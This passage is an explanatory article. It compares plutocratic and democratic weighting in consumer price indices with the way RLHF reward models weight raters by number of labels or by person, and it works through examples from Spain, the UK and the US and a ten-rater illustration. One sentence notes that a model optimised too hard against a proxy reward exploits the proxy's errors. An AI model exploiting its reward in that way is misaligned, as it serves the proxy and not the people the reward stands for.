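# Plutocratic and Democratic Weighting of Human Feedback in Reward Models

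## How price indices and reward models each reduce many people to one number

A consumer price index turns the purchases of many households into a single rate of inflation. A reward model turns many people's judgements of a language model's answers into one score per answer, and developers then train the language model to score well. Neither number can fit everybody, because households buy different things and people like different answers, so the result depends on how much each household or person counts. Economists call a price index plutocratic when it weights each household in proportion to its spending, and democratic when it weights every household equally. Developers of a reward model can likewise weight people in proportion to the number of judgements they supplied, or weight everyone equally.

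### The price index

Consumer price indices track the general level of prices for the goods and services that households buy to consume, according to *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's manual for statistical offices. Many countries introduced them to follow workers' living costs, so that wages could keep up with prices. Today governments also use them to adjust rents and social security payments, and central banks use them to set interest rates.

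The formula needs two ingredients. A price relative is a good's price now divided by its price in the base period. A budget share is the fraction of spending that goes to that good. Suppose a household spends 100 dollars a week in the base period, 60 on rent and 40 on food, and a year later rent has risen by 10% and food by 2%. With $s_i$ for the budget share of good $i$, and $p_i^0$ and $p_i^1$ for its price before and after, the index is

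$$I = \sum_i s_i \,\frac{p_i^1}{p_i^0} = 0.6 \times 1.10 + 0.4 \times 1.02 = 1.068,$$

which is inflation of 6.8%. Pricing the old basket again gives the same answer, since the same flat and the same groceries now cost 66 dollars plus 40.80 dollars.

A household with the opposite split, 40 on rent and 60 on food, would face the same prices but an inflation rate of 5.2%. If rent and food had both risen by 5%, every split would have given 5%. Weights affect the result only when the things they weight differ, and the same is true in reward models.

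Official indices apply the same idea to a much longer list of goods. In the *Handbook of Methods Chapter 17*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, an item's weight is its share of all households' combined spending. The textbook name for the formula above is a Laspeyres index. The IMF chapter explains that what most countries call a Laspeyres index is strictly a close variant, because the shares usually come from a household survey whose results arrive a year or more after it ends. Within narrow categories of goods, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2020) mostly multiplies price ratios together in a geometric mean instead of adding them, but the higher levels of the index are still weighted averages.

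### From comparisons to a score

Reward models come from a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model trained only to predict web text tends to continue a question with more text instead of answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the standard remedy into three steps. Developers first train the model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect human comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set this pattern, used about 10,000 examples for the instruction step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

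In the comparison step, a rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Each recorded choice is a label. Developers ask for comparisons because people can recognise good behaviour far more easily than they can define it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes this point at the start of its survey of how feedback methods combine conflicting judgements.

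Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

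When two responses have equal rewards, each wins 50% of the time. When the rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time. It wins about 88% of the time with a difference of 2, and about 95% with a difference of 3. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these percentages.

Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ones that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the logistic loss

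$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{labels}} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose, $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, and $\theta$ the adjustable parameters of the reward model. A label adds 0.31 to the loss if the reward model already puts the chosen response ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it puts that response behind by 1. Now take 100 labels on one pair of responses, 73 of them for response A. The loss is smallest where $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.73$, so the fitted difference is $\log(73/27)$, or 0.99. The reward gap simply encodes the share of labels that A won. Nothing in the sum records who gave a label, and a rater with 500 labels enters it 500 times.

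The reward model is usually a language model with a last layer that outputs one number, so it can score prompts and responses that no rater has seen. It is one function for everybody, fitted to all the labels together, and is called the pooled reward from here on.

In the final step the language model, written $\pi$ for the probabilities it gives to possible responses, learns to earn reward without straying too far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

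$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one. Developers include it because the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a model optimized too strongly for a proxy ends up exploiting the proxy's errors. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

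That setting affects minorities among the raters. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With two responses that were equally likely at the start and a reward gap of 1, the trained model would give the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$, matching its share of the labels. It would do so 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$ it would give the other response about once in 22,000 tries, although 27% of the labels favoured it. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that small errors in combining people's judgements can grow large at this stage.

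Some developers skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains the language model directly on the labels. It solves the same optimisation problem with the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so the question of whose labels count remains.

### Noise or real disagreement

Raters often disagree about the same pair of responses. According to Halpern and colleagues, reward modelling traditionally assumes that raters are interchangeable and that conflicting labels are noisy observations of one shared truth. Alternatively, raters may disagree because they hold different values or tastes, in which case fitting one reward is closer to holding a vote than to taking a measurement. In his lecture notes *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or signal among the field's open questions.

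Suppose rater $i$ prefers response A to response B with probability $p_i$ and has weight $w_i$, where the weights sum to 1. With plenty of labels, the fitted reward gap between A and B is $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P = \sum_i w_i p_i$ is the weighted share of choices that A wins.

If disagreement is only noise around a shared truth, every $p_i$ is the same number $p$, and $P$ equals $p$ whatever the weights, just as a price index rises by 5% under any weights if rent and food both rise by 5%. The weights affect only the precision of the estimate. Suppose one rater gives 900 labels and another gives 100. Counting each label equally uses the information in all 1,000. Counting each person equally makes the estimate only as precise as one from 360 equally counted labels, because half of it depends on the second rater's 100 labels. Under this assumption, weighting by labels is better statistics.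 Raters may also differ in care, and a developer would want to count the careful ones more. But as long as each rater picks the better response more often than not, every set of weights puts that response ahead.

When groups of raters have different preferences, the reward depends on how many labels each group supplies. For example, one group might prefer A to B 90% of the time and another only 20% of the time. If the groups have equal weight, A wins 55% of choices and leads by 0.20 in reward. If the second group supplies 70% of the labels, A wins only 41% and B leads by 0.36, even though no rater has changed their mind. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same proportions would not help, since it would only make the estimate of 41% more precise.

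A 55% win rate may come from a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent or from two camps that disagree, and a developer cannot tell which from the pooled figures because the Bradley-Terry fit is identical. Separating the cases requires knowing which labels came from the same person or group, but most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only the pooled probability as input. Some prominent systems go further and replace the raters' labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but if the minority really does want something else, it removes its preferences from the data.

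Neither account is right for every label. A rater who prefers an answer with an arithmetic error has probably made a mistake, but one who prefers a blunt reply to a warm one has not. Lambert points out that developers use preference labels mainly where no answer is correct, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. The assumption of a shared truth is therefore weakest on much of the material for which developers still need human preferences.

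### Human labels in current training

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, RLHF was the main method developers used to train a model further after its initial training. It is now one part of a longer process. The September 2026 version of Lambert's book groups the methods into training on example answers, tuning to preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. Where no program can check the answer, developers increasingly have a language model grade it against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt.

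Leading laboratories publish few details of how they train their models, but the chip maker NVIDIA describes the training of its open Nemotron models at length. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning relied primarily on verifiable rewards, followed by a stage on software engineering and then RLHF to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. Six months later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described using RLHF as the main method for training an "alignment teacher", a specialist model for chat, and collecting new preference data for it. Training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage as well, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). The weighting of raters therefore mainly affects how a model talks to people and what it treats as a good answer when nobody can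 look the answer up, and has little effect on whether it can solve an equation.

Even there, people no longer supply all the labels. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. Many recipes use both. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains its reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, including 10,000 from HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from HelpSteer3, which were both annotated by people. For some of the other pairs, a stronger model deliberately wrote the bad response and a weaker model wrote the good one. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA combined HelpSteer3, votes by users of the public comparison site Arena, and machine-generated safety data to train a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites evidence that such models generalise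 better than Bradley-Terry reward models.

It is not yet clear whether machine labels will displace human ones. Lambert reports that the two are about equally effective in academic comparisons, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, and machine labels are the reverse.

The question of weights remains when a model replaces human raters. If one model supplies every label, it holds all the weight, and its preferences come from its training and its developers' instructions. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, the labelling model picks the response that better fits a written principle, and someone has to choose the list of principles. Weights can also come from an existing reward model. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) needs no new human labels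 because it uses an existing open reward model for RLHF. Any imbalance among the people whose labels trained that reward model passes on to each language model trained against it.

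## Whose cost of living a price index measures

A statistical office can compute a price index without deciding how much each household should count. The weights come from all households' combined spending, so a household that spends ten times as much as its neighbour adds ten times as much to the totals, and the weights reflect its budget more than the neighbour's. An implicit weight is influence of this kind, which comes from the method of calculation whether or not anyone chose it.

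The economist S. J. Prais worked out the size of this weight in "Whose Cost of Living?" (1959). *Whose Inflation?* (Ley, 2005), which dates Prais's paper to 1958, builds on it to explain when and by how much the usual index differs from one that counts households equally.

### Prais's identity

Write $x_i^h$ for what household $h$ spends on good $i$, $x^h$ for everything it spends, and $s_i^h = x_i^h/x^h$ for its budget share. All $H$ households together spend $X$. If they face the same price relatives $R_i$, each household has a price index of its own:

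$$I^h = \sum_i s_i^h R_i.$$

Since $x_i^h = x^h s_i^h$, the official weight of a good is already an average of the households' budget shares:

$$\tilde s_i = \frac{1}{X}\sum_h x_i^h = \sum_h \frac{x^h}{X}\, s_i^h.$$

Multiplying by the price relatives and adding up over goods gives Prais's result:

$$I^P = \sum_i \tilde s_i R_i = \sum_h \frac{x^h}{X}\, I^h.$$

The official index is an average of household indices in which each household's weight is its share of all spending, $x^h/X$. The derivation only reorders the sums, so it needs no assumption about how people behave. The democratic index gives every household the same weight, $1/H$, so it equals $\sum_i \bar s_i R_i$, where $\bar s_i$ is the simple average of the households' budget shares.

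One household spends 900 a week, including 90 on food, and another spends 100, including 50 on food. Food prices then rise by 10% while other prices stay the same.

| | Household spending 900 | Household spending 100 | Plutocratic index | Democratic index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of food | 10% | 50% | 14% | 30% |
| Inflation | 1.0% | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.0% |

The plutocratic figure is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 1.4 percent, and the democratic figure is the simple average of the two households' rates, 3.0 percent. The plutocratic gap, the plutocratic figure minus the democratic one, is −1.6 percentage points.

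Both figures correctly describe the same event. To keep buying what they bought before, the household with the larger budget needs 9 more a week and the other needs 5 more. Together they need 14 more, which is 1.4% of their joint spending of 1,000. The plutocratic index measures this rise in their combined costs, while the democratic index measures the average of their percentage rises. Raising both budgets by either figure would not compensate both households. A 1.4% raise would give the first household 12.60 to meet an extra cost of 9, but the second only 1.40 to meet an extra cost of 5. A 3.0% raise would still give the second household only 3.

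Ley mentions that the econometrician Henri Theil arrived at plutocratic weights another way, by drawing prices at random so that every dollar of spending has the same chance of selection. Democratic weights would come from drawing a household first and then one of its dollars. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) quotes a description of plutocratic weighting as "one dollar, one vote". In feedback data, the plutocratic method is to draw a label at random, and the democratic method is to draw a rater first and then one of that rater's labels.

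ONS's *Democratic indices* (2014) points out that the name "democratic" is slightly misleading, because the index counts households equally, not people. If four people live in the household that spends 900 and one person lives in the other, counting people equally gives inflation of 1.8%, much closer to the plutocratic 1.4%. Bigger households tend to spend more in total, so counting people equally usually gives a result between the other two. But when the gap between the plutocratic and democratic indices is small, counting people instead of households can change its sign. In Spain in 1995, according to Ley, the official index rose by 0.050 points less than an index that counted households equally, but 0.009 points more than one that counted people equally. The economist John Muellbauer proposed a family of weights between the plutocratic and the democratic.

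### The household that the index fits best

In the example, the plutocratic weight of food is 14%, which is close to one household's food share and far from the other's. Ley reports that in 1974 Muellbauer searched real data for the household whose budget shares came closest to the weights of the UK index, and found it at the 71st percentile of household spending. Angus Deaton's *Getting Prices Right* (1998) puts the corresponding US household at the 75th percentile in 1990. For CPIH, the version of the UK index that includes owner-occupiers' housing costs, the ONS now places the household about two-thirds of the way up the spending distribution.

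The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002), an expert panel's review of the US index, describes Deaton's figure as a percentile of income, while Ley gives it as a percentile of spending. On either measure, roughly three-quarters of US households ranked below the household whose budget best matched the index.

In one sense the plutocratic index follows an average household. Dividing everybody's combined purchases by the number of households gives a basket whose cost changes exactly as the index does. In the example, this average household spends 500, of which 70 goes on food, and its inflation rate is 1.4%. That is not the average of the two households' rates, because a household with a larger budget contributes more to the average basket.

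Economists sometimes go further and treat a whole country as one "representative consumer", an imaginary person whose purchases match the average at any prices and incomes. The National Research Council panel explains that such a person can exist only if total demand does not depend on who holds the money, which requires everyone to spend an extra dollar in the same way. The panel calls it absurd to expect this to hold exactly. Even if it did, the representative consumer's cost of living would still be the plutocratic average of the individual ones. A model with only one consumer also cannot show redistribution, such as smokers becoming worse off relative to non-smokers when the price of tobacco rises.

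### What determines the size of the gap

Ley's decomposition starts from the weight of a single good. Let $\bar x$ be mean household spending, so that $X = H\bar x$, and subtract the democratic weight from the plutocratic one:

$$\tilde s_i - \bar s_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\frac{x^h}{\bar x} - 1\right) s_i^h = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{x}{\bar x},\, s_i\right).$$

A good's plutocratic weight minus its democratic weight equals the covariance, across households, between relative spending (a household's spending divided by the mean) and the share of the budget that goes to the good. In the example the mean is 500, so relative spending is 1.8 for one household and 0.2 for the other, which is 0.8 above and 0.8 below the average of 1. For food the covariance is therefore (0.8 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.50) / 2 = −0.16, which matches the 16 points by which food's plutocratic weight of 14% falls short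 of its democratic weight of 30%.

A covariance is a variance multiplied by a slope. Plot each household's budget share for a good against its relative spending, and draw the least-squares line through the points. The slope of the line, $\beta_i$, is the covariance divided by the variance of relative spending. Ley writes $\zeta$ for this variance, which is the square of the coefficient of variation of spending (the standard deviation divided by the mean). So

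$$\tilde s_i - \bar s_i = \zeta\,\beta_i, \qquad \zeta = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\bar x^2}.$$

One household's relative spending is 0.8 above the mean and the other's is 0.8 below, so $\zeta$ is 0.64. Food's budget share falls by 40 percentage points as relative spending rises by 1.6, a slope of −0.25. Multiplying 0.64 by −0.25 gives −0.16 again. Budget shares add up to one, so the slopes must add up to zero, and the slope for everything else is +0.25.

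To get from weights to inflation, multiply each difference in weight by the good's price relative and sum:

$$G = I^P - I^D = \zeta \sum_i \beta_i R_i = \zeta \sum_i \beta_i \,(R_i - \bar R).$$

In the example, this is 0.64 × (−0.25 × 1.10 + 0.25 × 1.00) = −0.016, which is the gap of −1.6 points. Subtracting the average price relative $\bar R$ doesn't change the sum, because the slopes add up to zero, but it separates each good's price change from the general rise. The gap is positive when prices rise fastest for goods that take a larger share of big budgets, and negative when they rise fastest for necessities.

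Adding up over goods before comparing households gives a shorter formula:

$$G = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{x}{\bar x},\, I^h\right).$$

The gap between the plutocratic and democratic indices is the covariance between how much households spend and how much inflation they face. This version uses no list of goods, so it is easier to adapt to raters and labels.

The decomposition also helps to explain the percentiles that Muellbauer and Deaton found. If budget shares change in a straight line with spending, the household whose budget matches the plutocratic weights spends $1+\zeta$ times the mean. In the example, that household spends 820, 14% of it on food. In the Spanish survey that Ley used, $\zeta$ was 0.496, so the matching household would spend about 1.5 times the mean. If budget shares instead change in a straight line with the logarithm of spending, and spending is lognormal (a bell curve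 on a logarithmic scale), the Spanish level of inequality puts the matching household at about the 74th percentile, close to the estimates for the UK and the US.

Plutocratic and democratic indexes differ only if households spend unequal amounts, their budget shares vary with how much they spend, and the prices of the goods concerned change by different amounts. Differences in taste alone are not enough. Vegetarians and meat eaters can face very different food inflation, but if households in both groups spend the same amount, a plutocratic index gives them the same weight as a democratic one does.

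Ley calls these three conditions jointly sufficient, but they are only necessary, because positive and negative terms in the sum can cancel. Suppose the household with the larger budget spends 10% on food and 45% on travel, the other spends 50% on food and 5% on travel, and both spend the remaining 45% on rent. If food and travel each rise by 10% while rent stays the same, both households face inflation of 5.5%. All three conditions hold, yet the gap is zero. Martin (2022), in *Democratic Aggregation*, a study of the US index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, adds the missing requirement that the differences between plutocratic and democratic weights must correlate with the price changes. If poorer households spend a larger share on food, for example, food prices must also rise faster or slower than average.

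### A gap that changes sign

Ley applied the formula to Spain over several years, combining a 1990–91 budget survey of about 21,000 households with 2,042 price series that covered food in 18 regions and other goods in 52 provinces. The price term in the table is $\sum_i \beta_i (R_i - \bar R)$, and multiplying it by $\zeta = 0.496$ gives the gap.

| Year | Official inflation (%) | Price term (points) | Plutocratic gap (points) |
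|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 5.271 | +0.212 | +0.105 |
| 1994 | 4.621 | −0.161 | −0.080 |
| 1995 | 4.079 | −0.101 | −0.050 |
| 1996 | 3.180 | +0.181 | +0.090 |
| 1997 | 2.494 | +0.252 | +0.125 |

Spending inequality and the slopes come from one survey and are the same in every row, so only prices can have changed the sign of the gap. The gap averages +0.04 points over the five years, less than half its typical single-year size of 0.09. Ley therefore warns that a long-run average can be misleading, and that a small gap in one period does little to predict the gap in the next.

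These numbers are small, and Ley could not calculate standard errors for them because the detailed price data were not public. Much larger gaps appear when prices change rapidly. Ley's survey of earlier work includes estimates for Argentina between 1989 and 1991, when annual inflation ranged from 220% to 10,781% and the gap ranged from +2.3 to +663 points. In Israel between 1981 and 1986, inflation ranged from 20% to 374% and the gap from −1.7 to +6.3 points. In most of the survey's estimates for Spain and the US, the gap is within about half a point of zero.

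The National Research Council panel describes a similar pattern in the US. It cites Mary Kokoski of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who found that a democratic index rose only 0.05% a year faster than the plutocratic one between 1987 and 1997. But it rose 0.5% a year faster from 1988 to 1990, 0.2% slower from 1990 to 1995, and 0.3% faster from 1995 to 1997. From 1988 to 1990, prices for the lowest-income fifth of households rose 1.6% a year faster than for the highest-income fifth.

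### The UK's democratic indices

The UK has run experiments that change only the weights, and it also has a regular index with democratic weights. In a 2014 study, the ONS kept the goods and prices of the official Consumer Prices Index (CPI) but counted households equally. Between 2003 and 2014, the official inflation rate was on average about 0.3 percentage points a year lower than the equally weighted rate. The difference was especially large in 2008 and close to zero around the start of 2010 and again in 2014. Among households without children, inflation in 2008 was 3.7% with official-style weights and 4.6% with equal weights. It was 2.9% for the fifth of these households with the highest spending and 6.2% for the fifth with the lowest.

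In 2017 the ONS repeated the exercise for CPIH. The plutocratic inflation rate averaged about 0.1 percentage points below the democratic rate from 2006 to 2016, with almost no difference from 2014 onwards. Out of every 1,000 pounds, the democratic weight was higher for food (106 against 87) and for housing and energy (347 against 300), but lower for transport (104 against 122). Education's democratic weight was 8, half its plutocratic weight of 16, because most households spend little on it and a few with large budgets spend a lot. These large differences in weights produced only a small average difference in inflation, which is possible under Ley's formula when relative prices do not favour one kind of budget for long.

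The ONS also tested whether excluding extreme households would bring the index close to the democratic one. When it dropped the top and bottom tenths of households, by income or by spending, the index stayed close to the plutocratic one. The index moved nearer to the democratic one only when the ONS removed the top 15% of households by spending and the bottom 5%. Plutocratic weighting thus affects the whole distribution, not just a few very rich households. A household that spends twice the mean still counts four times as much as one that spends half the mean.

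Since 2017 the ONS has published Household Costs Indices, which use democratic weights. In the ONS release of 27 November 2026, inflation for all households on this measure was 3.9% in the year to September 2026, against 3.5% for the CPI. The 0.4-point gap cannot all be attributed to weighting, because the two indices also cover different things. The Household Costs Indices include Council Tax, a local tax on homes that the CPI leaves out, which contributed 0.21 points to their rate. They also include mortgage interest and the tax on buying a home. Housing and household services account for 0.39 points of the difference between the two rates.

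The figures for December 2025 are even weaker evidence that weights explain the gap between the indices. In ONS's *Household Costs Indices for UK household groups* (2026), household costs rose by 3.6% and the CPI by 3.4%, but housing and household services contributed 0.43 points more to the household index than to the CPI. ONS attributes this mainly to owner-occupiers' housing costs. Other differences between the indices must have offset about half of the 0.43 points.

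Comparing income groups within the Household Costs Indices avoids the problem, since the same definition of costs applies to each group. In June 2026, inflation was 2.7% for the second-lowest tenth of households by income and 2.8% for the second-highest tenth. By September the order had reversed, with 4.1% for the lower group and 3.7% for the higher. The regulator's cap on household energy bills had risen by an estimated 13% in July, and energy takes a larger share of low-income budgets. The ONS had to use the 2025 weights in both months because of delays in processing survey data, so price changes alone caused the reversal, as in Spain.

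### Rarely bought goods

For the US, Martin estimated democratic versions of two official indices from December 2002 to June 2021. The main consumer price index keeps its weights fixed for two years at a time and uses the Lowe formula, a close relative of the Laspeyres formula. The chained index uses the Törnqvist formula, a geometric average of monthly price ratios, each weighted by the average of this month's and last month's budget shares. These weights keep up with spending, so the chained index reflects people's switching to goods that have become relatively cheaper. Prais's identity holds exactly for the Lowe index. The official Törnqvist index is not in general an average of household Törnqvist indices, so Martin defined the democratic version directly, as a geometric average with equal weights.

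No US household reports all its purchases in enough detail for this. One sample of households answers interviews about large and regular expenses, which make up about 75% of the spending in the index, and another keeps two-week diaries of food, clothing and other small purchases. Martin filled in each interviewed household's small purchases from the diary of a similar household. To find a match, Martin used a statistical model to predict spending from characteristics such as income, age and family size, then chose at random from the 20 diary households with the closest predictions.

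On average, the democratic Lowe index rose 0.08 points a year more than the plutocratic one, and the democratic Törnqvist index rose 0.19 points a year more than its plutocratic counterpart. Both differences were larger in 2008, at 0.33 and 0.61 points. From 2010, the Lowe difference was small and changed sign.

The Törnqvist formula, which accounts for households switching what they buy when a price rises, gives more than twice the difference. Martin compared the two formulas within each fifth of the spending distribution and found that switching lowered measured inflation by 0.14 points a year for the lowest fifth and by only 0.02 for the highest. This is evidence against one possible reason for the larger difference, which is that households with large budgets can switch more easily and so have lower measured inflation under the Törnqvist formula.

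The better explanation lies in goods that people rarely buy. Suppose all households spend $a$ on everyday goods in each period, and that in any one period a fraction $\rho$ of them also buy a car for $b$. With many households, the weight of cars is

$$\text{plutocratic: } \frac{\rho b}{a + \rho b}, \qquad \text{democratic: } \frac{\rho b}{a + b}.$$

The democratic weight is smaller whenever $\rho$ is below 1, even though the households do not differ in the long run. Suppose each household spends 2,000 a month on everyday goods and buys a car for 24,000 once every five years, so cars take 16.7% of every budget over the five years. In monthly data the plutocratic weight is also 16.7%, but the democratic weight is only 1.5%, because in any month 59 out of 60 households have a car share of zero, and the buyer's share of 92% counts only as much as each zero. The democratic weight is 10% with annual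 data and would be the correct 16.7% with five years of data.

The missing weight goes to things people pay for every month, above all rent. If rents rise faster than car prices, the democratic index rises faster than the plutocratic one even though all households face the same cost of living. For 2018 and 2019, Martin found that two rent categories and two vehicle categories accounted for slightly more than the entire Törnqvist gap. When Martin recalculated the Lowe index with quarterly and monthly household budgets instead of annual ones, its gap grew until it behaved much like the Törnqvist gap. Most of the difference between the two gaps therefore came from the short period over which the survey observed each household.

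One remedy is to group households before counting them equally. Martin pooled spending within each fifth of the population, so that the occasional car purchases averaged out, and then gave the five groups equal weight. The table shows how much the democratic index then exceeded the plutocratic one, in points a year.

| Formula | Single households | Fifths by annual spending | Fifths by annual income |
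|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Törnqvist | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With grouped households, the two formulas give nearly the same estimate, about 0.05 points a year. This is a better estimate of the effect of weighting than 0.19, but the weights within each group are still plutocratic, so the result leaves out any gap between households in the same fifth. Grouping households by monthly spending also works poorly, because a car purchase moves the buyer up the ranking in that month. In 2019, households that bought a vehicle ranked 29 percentiles higher on average than those that did not. Martin prefers to replace the purchase price with a value for each month's use of the car, as the US index already does for owner-occupied homes, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics was still developing such values for cars.

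The ONS handles a related problem in its Household Costs Indices. If fewer than 20% of households report any spending on a category, and the survey captures less than half of national spending on it, statisticians spread the national total across households according to how much each household spends on a broader category. Otherwise a handful of respondents would represent all the country's spending on a category such as paramedic services.

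Households can experience very different inflation even when the gap between the two indexes is small. Between December 2017 and December 2019, prices rose by about 4.2% under both the plutocratic and the democratic Lowe index. The rates for Martin's individual households ranged from about −5% to 25%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Changing the weights hardly changed the average because, in those two years, a household's inflation rate had little connection with how much it spent.

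These estimates also miss differences within categories of goods. Price collectors gather data from shops, so the estimates assign every household in a region the same price change for men's suits, whether it buys them at Brooks Brothers or Walmart. The National Research Council panel calls an index built this way only partly democratic, because spending still determines the weights within each category. Martin cites work by Xavier Jaravel that used barcode data on everyday goods and found larger differences between the top and bottom tenths by income than broad categories had shown. Martin therefore expects the true US gap to be larger than estimated.

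## Which raters a pooled reward model follows

The loss function counts labels without regard to who gave them, so when raters disagree, the pooled reward follows some more closely than others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls a rater's identity a hidden context because it affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model.

### Households and raters

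A household's inflation rate is the sum of each good's price relative multiplied by its budget share. A rater's preference between two responses can also be written as a weighted sum. Suppose responses have measurable attributes, such as length or warmth of tone, and rater $i$ puts weight $\theta_{ij}$ on attribute $j$. If the first response has $d_j$ more of attribute $j$ than the second, the rater's own reward difference is $\sum_j \theta_{ij} d_j$.

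| Price index | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Household | Rater |
| Spending | Number of labels |
| Budget share of a good | Weight the rater puts on an attribute of a response |
| Price relative of the good | Difference between two responses on that attribute |
| Household's own index | Rater's own reward difference |
| Official index | Pooled reward difference |

The third row is the weakest match. Budget shares are never negative and add up to one, so a household that spends a larger share on food must spend a smaller share on something else. But a rater's weights can all be large, and any of them can be negative. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the weights also reflects how consistently the rater chooses. A rater with a small weight on length may care little about it or may just be inattentive, and the labels look the same either way.

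Spending and label counts also have different causes. A household's spending reflects what it can afford, and total spending has a meaning outside the survey, since the plutocratic index measures how much more everybody's combined purchases cost. A paid annotator's label count depends mostly on working hours, speed and task allocation, so the total number of labels has little meaning beyond the dataset. The analogy with spending is closer when the raters are users, since people who use a product more have more chances to vote on its answers.

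Recruitment determines who provides labels. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list the usual recruitment channels, such as the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and the data company Scale AI, and argue that recruitment deserves much more discussion. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if the contractors do not represent the public, a language model trained on their pooled labels optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

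Weighting everyone in a dataset equally cannot make up for people who are missing from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most customers slightly but seriously harms the students who needed to hear about it. If 80% of customers have high incomes, they hold 80% of the weight even when each customer counts once.

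Finally, Prais's identity assumes that all households face the same prices, whereas raters usually judge different pairs of responses. If raters judge the same pairs, the identity applies to them almost unchanged.

### Ten raters and one attribute

Suppose ten raters repeatedly compare a longer response with a shorter one. Two give 400 labels each and prefer the longer response 80% of the time. The other eight give 25 labels each and prefer it 40% of the time. Length is a realistic source of disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) examined samples of disagreements from two feedback datasets and found that verbosity played a part in 38% of one sample and 44% of the other.

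| | Win rate of the longer response | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two frequent raters (800 labels) | 80% | +1.39 |
| Eight occasional raters (200 labels) | 40% | −0.41 |
| All raters, label weighting | 72% | +0.94 |
| All raters, person weighting | 48% | −0.08 |

Under label weighting, the win rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%, because the two frequent raters supply 80% of the labels. Under person weighting, it is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%, because they are two of the ten raters. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds, so it is positive under label weighting and negative under person weighting.

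If $\beta$ is 0.5 and both responses are equally likely at the start, the language model would give the longer response 87% of the time under label weighting and 46% of the time under person weighting after the final stage of training.

Ley's shorter formula for the plutocratic gap applies directly to the win rates. With $n_i$ for rater $i$'s number of labels, $\bar n$ for the average number and $p_i$ for the rater's win rate,

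$$P^{\text{label}} - P^{\text{person}} = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{n}{\bar n},\, p\right).$$

Raters give 100 labels on average, so the frequent raters give 4 times the average and the occasional raters give a quarter of it. The covariance is (2 × 3 × 0.80 − 8 × 0.75 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.24, which equals the gap of 24 percentage points.

Theoretical work on reward models often assumes person weighting without saying so. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) defines the pooled win probability as the simple average over annotators, which is 48% in this example. A developer who fits a reward model to all 1,000 labels gets 72%. The theorems still apply to the developer's data, but they describe a population in which each frequent rater counts as much as sixteen occasional ones.

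### Several attributes at once

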